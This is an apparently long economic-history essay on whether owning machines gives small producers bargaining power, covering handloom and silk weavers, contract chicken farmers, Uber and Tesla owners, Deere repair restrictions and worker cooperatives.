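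A person who has never learned design software can now describe a simple bracket and have an AI model write the instructions for its shape. This should make more one-off jobs worth doing, but design rarely held small producers back. In March 2020 the printer company Budmen designed a face shield in 24 hours, and 500 people downloaded the design within another day. They then had to find filament and wait for each shield to print.

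Cheaper robots could lower costs more, by emptying printers overnight and assembling the parts. If they halved the cost of the printed part in the earlier example to $1.50, moulding would become cheaper only after about 7,700 parts instead of 3,600. But the price of filament limits these savings. The median face shield in Novak and colleagues' study used 31 grams of filament, which cost 93 cents. Even if labour, electricity and the printer itself were all free, a part with that much filament would be cheaper to make with the $10,000 mould after about 13,700 copies. Factories can also buy the same robots, and the plastic pellets used in moulding cost much less than filament.

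## Home weavers and the electric motor

Home weavers competed with factories for more than a century, so they offer a much longer record than 3D printing does. English cotton weavers kept their handlooms and sank into poverty. French silk and ribbon weavers held out far longer, and in the 1890s some of them began running their looms on electricity.

### Why a handloom protected nobody

From the 1770s, new spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap and plentiful, and merchants needed people to weave it. A handloom cost little and was quick to learn, and the whole family could help. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes the years from about 1780 to 1800 as a golden age, when a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Some weavers rented their looms from merchants, but they too worked at home and largely chose their own hours.

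| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 213,000 |
| Their weekly earnings (shillings) | 20 | 8.25 | 6.25 |
| Power looms | very few | 14,150 | 100,000 |

(In the last column, the earnings are for 1830 and the other figures for 1833.)

The timing of the weavers' ruin doesn't quite fit the usual explanation, the power loom. About 85% of the fall in earnings between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820, when there were still few power looms and they were not yet much faster than handlooms. Even if each did the work of three handlooms, they replaced only about 42,000 weavers, while the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 over the same years. Anybody could buy a handloom and learn to use it, so owning one earned no rent. Newcomers probably lowered earnings at least as much as machines did in the early years, although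 the prospect of mechanization may also have helped merchants to push prices down.

The power loom then destroyed the handloom trade. By the mid-1820s, a power loom could weave up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and one boy could mind two power looms. At that speed, the 100,000 power looms of 1833 could do the work of 750,000 handlooms. Only 40,000 handloom weavers were left in 1850, and 3,000 in 1862.

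Owning the older machine did not stop this. Suppose a factory can weave a piece of cloth for 2 shillings. No merchant will pay a hand weaver more than that, whoever owns her loom, and if the piece takes her two days, she earns at most a shilling a day. She can't escape by selling the loom either, because the only potential buyers are in the same position.

A weaver who owns her loom also has to maintain it. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce figures for a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, who could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and spent 5.25 of them on loom repairs, rent and similar costs. By 1833 such a family could earn only 12 shillings, but those costs still came to 4.25, so their share of the family's income had risen from about a tenth to more than a third.

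Many weavers responded by working longer. By the 1830s people thought they worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Longer hours made sense for each family, but together the weavers put more cloth on the market and pushed its price down further. They had little chance of agreeing to work less. The government stopped workers from combining to raise wages, and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832.

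By 1820 factory workers earned about 25% more than handloom weavers, yet the weavers stayed in their trade. The economic historian David Landes attributed this to the obstinacy of men who would not give up their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the explanation but point out that there were few other jobs. Britain's cotton factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820, and many of those who worked the new looms were women and children, whom owners could pay less.

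### Lyon's looms and the merchants' silk

Lyon's silk weavers had a more valuable skill and a better machine. Between 1800 and 1820 they perfected the industrial use of the Jacquard loom, which wove a pattern from instructions on punched cards. A weaver could switch cheaply from one complicated cloth to another by changing the cards. According to a course document from Université Lyon 2, the trade employed about half the city's workers, and each master weaver owned one or two looms and worked at home.

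But merchants, not the master weavers, owned the silk. The merchants also chose the designs, placed the orders, sold the cloth and paid the weavers a price for their work. Raw silk was expensive and fashions changed, so few weavers could afford to buy their own and risk not finding a customer. The rest could use their looms only when a merchant supplied the silk.

The bargaining rule shows why weavers wanted a minimum price. Suppose a merchant would pay up to 20 francs for weaving a length of silk, and a weaver needs 10 to make the job worthwhile. If they could deal only with each other, an equal split would give the weaver 15. But when trade is slack and other looms are idle, the merchant can find somebody who will do it for 11. A minimum of 15 prevents this if everyone observes it.

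In October 1831, during a slump, the head of the local administration brought merchants and weavers together to agree on such a price list, known as the *tarif*. Many merchants refused to honour it. The weavers revolted on 21 November and soon controlled Lyon, France's second city. The government sent 20,000 soldiers and annulled the *tarif* on 7 December, according to Pièces et main d’œuvre's *Bleue comme une orange*.

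The master weavers were small employers who owned their equipment, yet they fought alongside their hired journeymen for what was in effect a minimum wage. Modern farmers and drivers who own their machines but depend on one buyer have a similar problem. Lyon's weavers had many merchants to choose from, but that helped little when most were cutting the prices they paid weavers.

### Electricity by the month in Saint-Étienne

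Saint-Étienne, about 50 kilometres from Lyon, made ribbons in much the same way. In *Note sur le transport électrique de la force motrice à domicile*, Simon counted about 30,000 ribbon looms in and around the city in 1898. Most belonged to heads of small workshops, who had two or three each. Merchants supplied the silk and cotton and paid by the metre. Foreign producers were making ordinary ribbons more cheaply, so the hand-driven looms could compete only in luxury goods, and the small workshops seemed likely to disappear.

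Steam power had favoured factories because one large engine drove many machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to be close together. Electricity could travel along a wire to a small motor anywhere. In 1891 investors founded the Compagnie Électrique de la Loire, mainly to drive ribbon looms. It built hydroelectric stations up to 40 kilometres away and steam-driven ones in the city. By 1898 it was supplying about 2,500 looms, or roughly one in twelve.

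Simon thought this number surprisingly low. He attributed it partly to early technical difficulties and partly to weavers' fear that the company would raise its prices once they depended on it. The city also feared a monopoly, so it let the electric tram company sell power to homes too. By the end of that summer, 260 weavers had signed up about 650 looms with the new supplier.

The terms of the new supplier's contract reassured them. Power cost 10 francs a month for each loom, and the supplier could never raise this price, even at renewal. Weavers could rent a motor for another franc per loom or buy a suitable one from any maker. If a merchant left a weaver without silk for more than two days, the supplier reduced the bill. But it could cut off anyone who had not paid within five days of receiving the bill.

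Within the city, the gas company used its own contract to stop the electricity company from lighting the workshops whose looms ran on electricity. Fumes from gas lamps spoiled some of the dyes, and weavers could match colours properly only by daylight or electric light. Weavers in the countryside, where the gas company had no such right, could use electric lamps.

### What the towns added

The weavers' towns also helped them survive bad years, according to Piore and Sabel's *Capitalismo y producción en masa* (1987), a Spanish translation of a chapter from their book *The Second Industrial Divide*. Lyon had a loan fund for weavers. Saint-Étienne charged the highest municipal taxes in France and used them to insure people who lost their work, which kept skilled weavers in the trade during slumps. Such support gave a weaver something to live on while she waited for a better order. Both towns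 also had bodies that guaranteed the quality of local products, which discouraged producers from competing by lowering quality.

Lyon also had an arbitration council, where merchants and master weavers settled disputes between members of the two groups. Merchants held a majority of one when Napoleon's government created it in 1806. A weaver who thought a merchant had cheated him could get a ruling from people who knew the trade, without a long lawsuit. This was useful, but enforcing the agreed price for one piece of cloth is a much smaller power than setting a minimum price for every piece, which the weavers had failed to secure in 1831.

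Towards the end of the century, Saint-Étienne's ribbon weavers used their influence over the socialist city government to regulate the hours when their looms received power. If the current stopped in the evening, a weaver could not undercut her neighbours by working until midnight. Because the weavers depended on a shared power supply, the limit was fairly easy to enforce, whereas England's cotton weavers had no way to stop each other from working ever longer hours.

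Piore and Sabel describe how these towns kept production and innovation going, but say much less about what the weavers earned, so it is hard to tell how far the institutions improved the weavers' terms rather than just keeping them in business.

The system lasted a long time. Musée d’Art et d’Industrie de Saint-Étienne's *La mécanique de l’art* gives 30,000 ribbon weavers in about 1870 and 15,000 in about 1920, and Piore and Sabel date the end of Saint-Étienne's small-workshop system to around the middle of the twentieth century. They also describe a network of specialized firms in Lyon that survived until the 1960s. Lyon's last family silk workshop, which had both hand and mechanical looms, closed in 1996, according to Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes Tourisme's *Mattelon Silk Workshop*.

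### Why shared power did not save Coventry

Coventry tried something similar with steam. Searby's *Paternalism, Disturbance and Parliamentary Reform* reports that the city had about 5,000 ribbon looms in 1830, and that master weavers owned or hired most of them in ones and twos. From about 1850 builders put up "cottage factories", rows of houses with workshops that shared an engine. Historic England's *Textile workers* (2020) describes one with 67 houses, where weavers paid rent for their home, workshop and loom power.

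These weavers also had a list of minimum prices, though they struggled to enforce it in a trade that anyone could enter. In 1860 Britain signed a treaty that let French ribbons in without duty. The weavers struck that summer, lost, and gave up the list. One Coventry manufacturer recalled about seventy rich firms in the ribbon trade before the treaty and counted "six very poor ones" by 1905.

Much of the new competition came from French and Swiss weavers who also worked at home or in small workshops, so factories were not the main cause. The French were stronger in design, and neither cheap power nor a local price list could make up for that. A price list protects weavers only if buyers can't go to another town, and after 1860 they could go to Saint-Étienne.

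### Was the factory inevitable?

People were arguing about whether weaving would move to factories when most looms were still in homes. *The fate of collective manufactures in the industrial world* (2009) recounts an imaginary debate, written by a Lyon resident in 1822, in which an American visitor argues that factories are bound to take over.

The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin took the opposite view in *Fields, Factories and Workshops* (1899). He collected examples of surviving small industries across Europe, and argued that large firms often succeeded because they controlled buying and selling rather than because they produced goods more cheaply. He expected electricity to make small workshops even more competitive, and hoped that people would combine industrial work with farming.

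Kropotkin's point about buying and selling fits Lyon well, where merchants dominated the trade though they owned few of the looms. But he probably expected too much of electricity. Although a motor removes the factory's advantage of cheap power, the factory can still buy materials in bulk, keep specialized machines busy and spread the cost of a design over more cloth.

Sabel and Zeitlin (1985) revived the argument more carefully in *Historical Alternatives to Mass Production*. Piore and Sabel, whose chapter draws on that article, argue that the same technical knowledge can lead to different kinds of machine. Some produce huge numbers of one item with little skilled labour, while others help skilled people switch between many items. Which kind gets developed depends partly on who has the money and power to choose. Once firms have paid for one kind of equipment and trained people to use it,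 the alternative looks risky, even if it might have turned out better. Mass production could therefore become dominant without being the best method everywhere.

Lyon is one of Piore and Sabel's main examples of the alternative, which they call flexible specialization. When disease killed French silkworms in the 1850s and silk became expensive, Lyon's producers developed new dyeing techniques. When customers turned to cheaper fabrics in the 1870s and 1880s, the producers mixed in Asian silk and improved their printing. In the 1930s they worked out new ways to weave artificial fibres. Piore and Sabel blame the end of the system on the French government, which encouraged mergers in the 1960s that brought local firms under large companies that wanted to mass-produce.

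Other economic historians give more weight to cost and demand. Landes argued in 1986 that gathering workers under one roof was rarely profitable until powered machinery made it cheaper. He was replying to the economist Stephen Marglin, who had claimed that factories spread because they gave owners control over workers. Alfred Chandler, the historian of American business, traced large-scale production to the railways, which joined small local markets into one big enough to absorb the output.

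The economist Frank Taussig had already applied this reasoning to silk in 1915. In *The Silk Manufacture, continued*, he argued that machinery is profitable only when a producer can sell large quantities of one article. Small French workshops kept the trade in unusual and expensive silks, which sold only in small quantities. American factories took the trade in standard ribbons, and handlooms disappeared from the United States. As more people could afford silk, demand shifted toward the kind that factories made best. Taussig thought electric looms gave household weavers an unusually good chance in silk, but he expected factories to win in most industries.

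His figures for the Lyon region support the general direction of his argument. The number of handlooms fell from 105,000 in 1873 to 60,000 in 1903, while power looms rose from about 6,000 to 38,000. Some of those power looms must have been in homes, so the figures overstate the shift to factories. Still, handloom weaving was declining long before the government started promoting mergers. But Piore and Sabel have a good answer for the later period. When Lyon lost its specialized silk production, much of it went to Como in Italy, where it was still flourishing in the 1980s.

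Both sides accept that small workshops do well when customers want variety. They disagree about how much of the market wants variety, and whether a government or a town can increase that share. Resolving these questions would not show how much bargaining power the weavers had, since a workshop can survive for decades on poor terms.

*Gary Herrigel's Manufacturing Possibilities* (2011), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, criticizes a later writer of the same school for treating power as unimportant in economic life. This criticism is less fair to Piore and Sabel, who think power helps decide which technologies people develop. But they may underrate power within the towns they admire. They describe a world so fluid that any employee might become a subcontractor and any subcontractor a merchant. In 1881, by the Saint-Étienne museum's count, 5,425 heads of home workshops depended on 230 merchants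 for their orders, so only a few of them could have become merchants.

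## Chicken farmers and drivers who own their machines

Lyon's weavers owned their looms, but merchants supplied the silk and set the price of the work. Most American chicken farmers are in much the same position today, with far more money at stake. They borrow to build long, climate-controlled sheds and raise birds that belong to a processing company such as Tyson. The company delivers chicks and feed, pays for the vet, and collects the birds for slaughter about seven weeks later. The farmer provides the sheds, the labour and most of the energy, and gets a fee for each pound of live chicken. Farmers on such contracts raise 96% of the country's meat chickens, according to *Poultry Grower Payment Systems and Capital Improvement Systems* (2025), in which the US Department of Agriculture set out new rules for the industry.

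### A loan for a building with one use

In 2011, four equipped chicken houses cost about $924,000, not including the land. A more recent estimate for a farm with eight larger houses is almost $6 million. Banks often spread loans for these farms over 20 years to keep the payments manageable. In 2011, farmers who had been in the business for less than six years owed an average of 51% of the value of their assets, and a quarter of them owed at least 77%.

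Contracts are usually much shorter than loans, and many cover a single flock. Chicken houses are nearly useless for anything but poultry, and trucking feed and live birds is expensive, so processors want farms within about 50 miles. Over half of farmers have only one or two processors in their area, and nearly half of those with two said they couldn't switch to the other. Each company has its own technical requirements, so a farmer who switches may have to buy new equipment.

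It matters a great deal whether the farmer and the processor bargain before or after she builds the chicken house. Suppose the house's work is worth $70,000 a year to the processor, and the farmer pays $20,000 a year to run it and $30,000 a year on her loan. If they bargain before she builds, they have $20,000 a year to share, so an equal split gives her a fee of $60,000 and a profit of $10,000.

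Once she has built the house, she owes the $30,000 whether or not any chicks arrive. The gain from a deal is now $70,000 minus the running costs, or $50,000. If they split it equally, her fee covers her running costs plus $25,000, for a total of $45,000. She loses $5,000 a year at that fee, but she accepts it because she would lose $30,000 if the house stood empty. Economists call this hold-up. A second processor that offered her $60,000 would solve the problem, since the first would have to match the offer or do without her house.

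MacDonald and Key, in *Market Power in Poultry Production Contracting*, looked for this effect in a 2006 survey of about 1,500 contract farmers. Those with one processor in their area received 4.82 cents a pound, 6% less than the 5.14 cents paid where there were four or more. The gap was about 8% once the researchers allowed for differences between farms and contracts. Because most of the fee goes on costs, a lower fee reduces what the farmer keeps by a larger percentage. In 2011 the average farmer received $57.70 per 1,000 pounds and had $25.86 left after running costs and interest, so an 8% lower fee would have cost her nearly a fifth of what was left.

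Farmers can see the danger before they borrow, which gives them some protection. Processors have to attract new farmers, and in 2011 contracts averaged seven years for newcomers with only one processor nearby, compared with less than a year for experienced farmers with at least four. Farmers also protect themselves by building less. An earlier study cited by MacDonald and Key found that farmers with fewer processors nearby started with fewer chicken houses.

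Chicken farmers had a median household income of $68,455 in 2011, compared with $50,504 for all American households, according to WATTAgNet's *Contract broiler grower incomes exceed those of other farm households*. Their incomes were more spread out than those of other farmers, and a fifth of them had over $143,000. But these figures include everything a household earns, and in 57% of the households somebody had a job off the farm. USDA Economic Research Service's *Small Farms Still Important in Broiler Production* points out that such alternatives limit the processors' power. A farmer whose husband teaches at the local school can survive a bad contract for longer, so part of her bargaining power still comes from his wages.

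### Pay by rank

Processors rank the farmers whose flocks they collect in the same week, a system known as a tournament. They calculate the cost of each farmer's chicks and feed per pound of chicken delivered and compare it with the group's average. Farmers below the average get more than the base rate, and the others get less.

Suppose three farmers each deliver 300,000 pounds of chicken at a base rate of 6 cents a pound, and the processor adjusts each farmer's rate up or down by the full difference from the average. For the second flock, one of the farmers, Ben, happens to get weak chicks, which eat more feed for each pound they gain.

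| Farmer | First flock: cost per pound | First flock: pay | Second flock: cost per pound | Second flock: pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 33 cents | $21,000 | 33 cents | $24,000 |
| Ben | 34 cents | $18,000 | 37 cents | $12,000 |
| Carla | 35 cents | $15,000 | 35 cents | $18,000 |
| Total | | $54,000 | | $54,000 |

Ben worked just as well the second time but lost a third of his pay, while the processor's bill stayed the same. The farmers can't raise their total pay by working harder. If all three cut their costs by a cent a pound, the average also falls by a cent, so nobody's pay changes and the processor saves $9,000.

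Under a tournament, a poor batch of feed that raises everyone's costs equally doesn't lower anyone's pay, as it would under a fixed target, because the farmers' ranking stays the same. Tournaments also reward skill, and some farmers defended them to USDA for that reason. But the comparison is fair only if the processor treats all the farmers alike, and the processor chooses the chicks, how many to put in each house, when to slaughter them and which flocks to compare.

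### A rule on hold

In January 2025 USDA concluded that several common practices were unfair, deceptive or both. Farmers could easily mistake the base rate for a minimum, though about half would earn less than that on any flock. Processors made no firm promises about the quality of the chicks and feed they supplied. They also pressed farmers to pay for new equipment without explaining what return to expect, and farmers complained that some of the equipment was merely cosmetic.

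The new rule would bar processors from using rankings to cut a farmer's pay below the stated rate, though they could still add bonuses. If payments based on rankings exceeded 25% of all payments to the farmers supplying a plant, USDA would presume that the processor was breaking the law. At four plants whose records USDA had examined, the share ranged from 11% to 25%. Processors would also have to compare farmers fairly and explain the purpose and likely return of any investment over $12,500 that they asked a farmer to make.

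The rule was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but USDA (2026) postponed it until 31 December 2027 and is reconsidering it. The department cited the cost to the industry and a request from Congress. About 2,700 of the 2,800 comments it received opposed the delay, though about 2,600 of those were form letters.

The industry's trade association welcomed the decision. NCC Washington Report's *USDA Officially Delays Poultry Payment Rule* (2026) argues that the rule would have effectively banned performance bonuses and forced processors to pay everyone the same rate. This is an exaggeration, since the rule allows bonuses. The newsletter's warning that less efficient farming could raise the price of chicken is more credible, and USDA accepts that possibility.

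The rule would make farmers' incomes steadier and their contracts easier to compare, but it would not give them much more bargaining power. USDA did not expect total payments to farmers to rise. An earlier rule may do more to keep farmers' chicken houses from sitting empty, because it requires contracts to guarantee a minimum number of flocks a year (Hogan Lovells, *USDA releases final rule on transparency in broiler contracting*).

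### Uber drivers and the hidden fare

Ride-hailing drivers can sell their cars or drive them for another app, so they lose less by quitting than farmers who own chicken houses. But the platform controls access to passengers. It sets the fares, chooses which driver to offer each trip to, and decides how much the driver earns from it.

Uber initially kept 20% of each fare in Britain, and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see the fare in their earnings reports, and Uber barred them from asking passengers about it, so they couldn't tell how much Uber was keeping.

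*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses records that 258 drivers obtained with help from a nonprofit, Worker Info Exchange. The drivers relied on data-protection law, which entitles people in Britain to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Their records covered over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
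|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time on the way to passengers or carrying them | £37.01 | £35.91 |

(Drivers still have to pay for the car, fuel and insurance out of this.)

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, as the company had claimed, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips. The amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose by 38% per hour of driving, from £8.47 to £11.70, although some of that increase may be inflation.

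Drivers also spent longer waiting, and in most months since 2023 they spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that waiting counts as working time, but Uber still pays drivers only from when they set off to collect a passenger. Extra drivers therefore cost Uber nothing while they wait, and they make other drivers easier to replace.

Dynamic pricing also made some of the drivers' knowledge worthless. Experienced drivers learn which hours and districts pay well. To test how useful this knowledge was, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on each year's trips to predict pay in the next. The model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average. The model trained on 2023 trips worked well for 2024, so drivers can probably learn the new patterns until Uber changes them again.

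The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The drivers were volunteers, who may have been unhappier with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain, and drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently recruited thousands more. If competition from those recruits lowered pay, that would also be a reason not to rely on car ownership to protect drivers' bargaining power. English cotton weavers had the same problem because anyone could buy a loom.

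### Tesla's promise to car owners

A self-driving car resembles the robot in Freeman's thought experiment because it could earn fares while its owner slept. Tesla has encouraged owners to expect this for a decade. In 2016 it told buyers they would be able to use their cars' self-driving software for paid rides, but only on Tesla's own network. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted a million robotaxis within about a year, and Tesla estimated that each could earn around $30,000 a year.

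Private owners still can't add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi service. In September 2026 Tesla began looking for businesses to buy fleets of its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, but it left out people who had already paid for self-driving software (Dow, 2026, *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*). The next month it set a target of April to June 2027 for the first customer-owned cars, all Model Ys, to join the service. Tesla has yet to explain what owners would earn or how insurance would work, according to *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026).

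The service they would join is tiny. Fred Lambert reports that it had eight active cars in Austin during one week in September (*Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, 2026) and 34 in Houston in October (*Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, 2026).

If the scheme starts, owners will depend on Tesla more than Uber drivers depend on Uber. Uber drivers can switch to another app, but a Tesla owner would need the company's permission to earn fares with its software anywhere else. Tesla could also raise its cut after people had bought their cars, or put more of its own cars on the same streets. An owner who refused the new terms would be better off than a chicken farmer because her family could still use the car, but she would lose the income that might have justified buying it.

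Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, argues that the offer to fleet buyers makes no sense, because Tesla would keep a profitable business for itself. But companies such as McDonald's let other people pay for profitable outlets in return for a share of the sales. Still, he gives a fair warning in the example of MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company that bought thousands of Teslas in the hope that they would become robotaxis, and went bankrupt. Tesla had also cut the price of new cars, which reduced the value of MisterGreen's used ones.

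### Tractors that only a dealer could fix

Farmers who own a John Deere tractor can sell their crops to many buyers, but until recently they often had only one company to turn to for repairs. A fault in a modern tractor's electronics can stop it working until somebody uses the manufacturer's software to diagnose the problem. Deere gave the full version of that software only to its authorized dealers.

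Delay often costs more than the repair. Suppose a combine harvester breaks down and the farmer loses $4,000 of crops for each day it stands idle. An independent mechanic could fix it the same day for $500 if he had the software. The dealer charges $1,500 and can't come for two days, so the breakdown costs the farmer $9,500.

Competition doesn't fully protect farmers from expensive repairs. Deere's rivals should force it to offset those repairs with lower tractor prices, but only if buyers can predict many years of repair bills. Farmers who already own a tractor also can't easily switch when a manufacturer tightens its rules. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about Kodak's photocopiers in 1992.

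The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Deere in January 2025, and five states joined the case. The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026) reports that Deere will pay $1 million and must give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers for ten years. It must also share any new tool once more than half of its dealers have it. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, who had voted against bringing the case, says Deere has until the end of 2026 to provide the tools.

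This is a real gain for farmers, but it has limits. Deere may still charge for access on terms that Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* describes as "fair and reasonable", and the two sides could disagree about what that means. Many tractors will also outlast the ten years.

Farmers had already reached a separate $99 million settlement with Deere over past repair costs. After legal fees, this comes to about $395 for each of more than 200,000 farmers. Willie Cade, a campaigner quoted in 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, calculates that this is less than one dealer visit costs.

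State laws offer a more lasting remedy. By January 2026 six states, including California and New York, had right-to-repair laws in force, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026). Most of these laws cover consumer electronics, but Colorado has had one for farm equipment since 2024. A repair law lets owners choose among many repairers. This strengthens their bargaining position with the dealer even if they never use an independent mechanic, because the dealer knows they could.

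### How owners have won better terms

Having several buyers nearby helps chicken farmers only if those buyers compete for them. One processor, Koch Foods, penalized farmers who tried to leave for a competitor, until the Justice Department sued and obtained compensation for the farmers. In 2024 some of the largest processors settled claims that they had agreed not to recruit each other's farmers.

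Regulators can also make a buyer need more suppliers. In 2011 the processor George's bought a Tyson plant in Virginia's Shenandoah Valley, leaving local farmers with two possible buyers instead of three. The Justice Department sued, then let the deal stand on condition that George's expand the plant. Running a bigger plant half empty is expensive, so George's had a reason to keep farmers willing to supply it.

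Owners can also bargain as a group. California's peach growers have negotiated jointly with canneries since the 1920s. Chicken farmers would find this harder because they don't own the birds. Federal law protects farmers who join a bargaining association, but it doesn't require processors to negotiate with one. Ride-hailing drivers have made more progress. As independent businesses, they risked breaking competition law if they agreed on prices, but Massachusetts in 2024 and California in 2025 gave them the right to unionize and bargain collectively.

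Ratings also tie people to a platform, because someone who leaves has to rebuild a reputation from nothing. A European Union directive gives platform workers the right to take their ratings with them, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. That right should help freelancers, whose clients choose them by reputation. It will probably help drivers less, since passengers mostly accept whichever car the app sends.

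A chicken house is so specialized that a farmer's best time to bargain is before she borrows the money to build it. A contract that lasted as long as the loan would remove most of the danger, but few processors will offer one to a farmer who negotiates alone. Her lender has more influence but often has little reason to turn down a farmer with a weak contract, because the US government guarantees many of these loans and covers up to 95% of the lender's losses. Since 2009 the agency that provides the guarantees has required contracts of at least three years with a minimum number of flocks. It could demand much longer contracts, and it has good reason to, because taxpayers bear most of the loss when a processor abandons a farmer.

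## Worker cooperatives and rural electric cooperatives

Chicken farmers own their sheds but not the birds, which lets the processor set most of their terms. Workers can avoid this problem by owning the whole business together in a worker cooperative. They govern the firm themselves, usually with one vote each, so no outside owner can replace them with machines against their will. A user cooperative belongs to its customers instead. This difference matters if machines do most of the work, because a firm can then have few workers but still have many customers.

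### Pay and job security

Some of the best evidence on worker cooperatives comes from plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest. Workers founded the first cooperative mill in 1921, and between 1968 and 1986 such mills made 40% to 50% of the region's plywood. Members elected the board, and nearly all earned the same hourly wage. The cooperatives used much the same machines as conventional mills nearby and sold at the same market price, so the main difference was ownership.

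*The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (Craig and Pencavel, 1992) uses records from 41 mills in Washington state to estimate how mills responded to changes in the price of plywood. The estimates imply the following responses to a 10% fall in that price.

| Type of mill | Hourly pay | Hours per worker | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | −9.4% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Unionized | −1.9% | −3.7% | −7.0% |
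| Non-union | +0.2% | −7.3% | −6.1% |

(Only nine of the mills were non-union, so the last row is imprecise.)

When the price of plywood fell, conventional mills cut jobs and hours, while cooperative members kept their jobs and took lower pay. This is what one would expect if the people voting on layoffs could lose their own jobs. But owning the mill did not protect members from the drop in price, because each mill was too small to influence the price of plywood or logs.

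Italy has far more worker cooperatives, and the pattern is similar but weaker there. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) compared about 2,000 cooperatives with over 150,000 conventional workplaces between 1982 and 1994. A temporary 10% rise in a firm's sales raised pay by about 1% in cooperatives and by 0.3% to 0.5% in conventional firms. It raised employment by about 2.5% in cooperatives and almost 4% in conventional firms. *New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives* (Burdín and Dean, 2009) used social security records for every cooperative in Uruguay and also found that cooperatives and conventional firms adjusted pay and jobs differently.

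The Italian cooperatives paid about 14% less than conventional firms. Pencavel and colleagues estimated this gap by following people who moved between the two, so differences in schooling or lasting ability don't explain it. Some workers may have accepted lower pay for a safer job and a say in running the firm. But Italian cooperatives at the time didn't have to pay the minimum rates in national union contracts, so part of the gap may reflect weaker wage protection.

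*Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2025), a newer Italian study, suggests that the gap is smaller. It compares firms bought by their employees, often when the firm was in trouble, with similar firms that restructured under conventional owners. Weekly wages at the employee-bought firms fell by 9.3% relative to the others. After accounting for the profits that members could receive, the estimated fall was 5.3%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The best-paid employees took the largest wage cuts, and the new cooperatives were more likely to have no managers.

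Many employees did not want to take part in these buyouts. Employment fell by about 35% at first, mostly because people left voluntarily, though the gap closed within about three years. Joining usually meant contributing unemployment benefits to the new firm's capital, so workers who stayed risked losing those benefits if the firm failed. Those who stayed were 12.8 percentage points more likely than workers in the comparison firms to have a job within the next two years, at the same firm or another.

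### Productivity and survival

Critics of worker cooperatives have long argued that members will slack off because each gets only a small part of what her own effort earns. Supporters reply that members watch each other and share ideas they might keep from a boss. In the plywood industry, at least, cooperatives spent less on supervision. They had one or two supervisors per shift, while conventional mills had six or seven, according to a survey cited in Craig and Pencavel's *Participation and Productivity* (1995).

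Craig and Pencavel compared 34 mills, seven of them cooperatives, and found that the cooperatives produced 6% to 14% more from the same labour, logs and machinery. They seem to have got more plywood from each log rather than from each hour of work. The estimates are imprecise, and the economist Henry Farber pointed out in a comment published with the study that the cooperatives made a different mix of products, which could explain some of the gap. Craig and Pencavel concluded that worker ownership brought neither a major gain nor a major loss in efficiency. Benveniste likewise found no clear difference in value added per worker in Italy, although revenue per worker fell.

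Plywood-making was just as monotonous in the cooperative mills as in conventional ones, and accidents were more common. Members were more willing to report injuries, but researchers who studied the mills thought the cooperatives also gave safety a low priority.

Worker cooperatives also seem to last at least as long as other firms. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, followed 29,125 Uruguayan firms founded between 1997 and 2009, of which 223 were worker-managed. Among firms that started with at least six workers, and after allowing for the cooperatives' lower taxes, a worker-managed firm was 29% less likely to close at any given age. Worker-managed firms may have unusually committed founders, so the legal form may not explain the whole difference. But the result is evidence against the idea that worker cooperatives are rare because they tend to fail.

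A cooperative can survive at its members' expense. Dean (2024), in *Worker takeovers*, found that Uruguayan firms rescued by their employees lasted longer than conventional firms or other cooperatives, but paid less than both. Skilled workers left, and some who stayed had skills that were less useful in the new firm. This may still be a good deal for a worker with no better job available, but it hardly suggests that ownership gave her a strong position in the labor market.

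### How Mondragon pools its risks

Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, has done more than any other cooperative group to protect members from the failure of a single firm. Five graduates of a technical school founded its first cooperative in 1956, encouraged by the school's founder, the priest José María Arizmendiarrieta. The group now has about 80 cooperatives and 70,000 workers, who make machine tools and car parts, run supermarkets and work in a bank and a university.

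A new member typically contributes around €15,000, often in instalments. The cooperative keeps part of its profit in common reserves and credits another part to members' individual accounts. Members receive interest on these accounts, but usually can't withdraw the money until they leave or retire. This gives the firm capital it doesn't have to borrow, but it also makes much of a member's savings depend on her employer.

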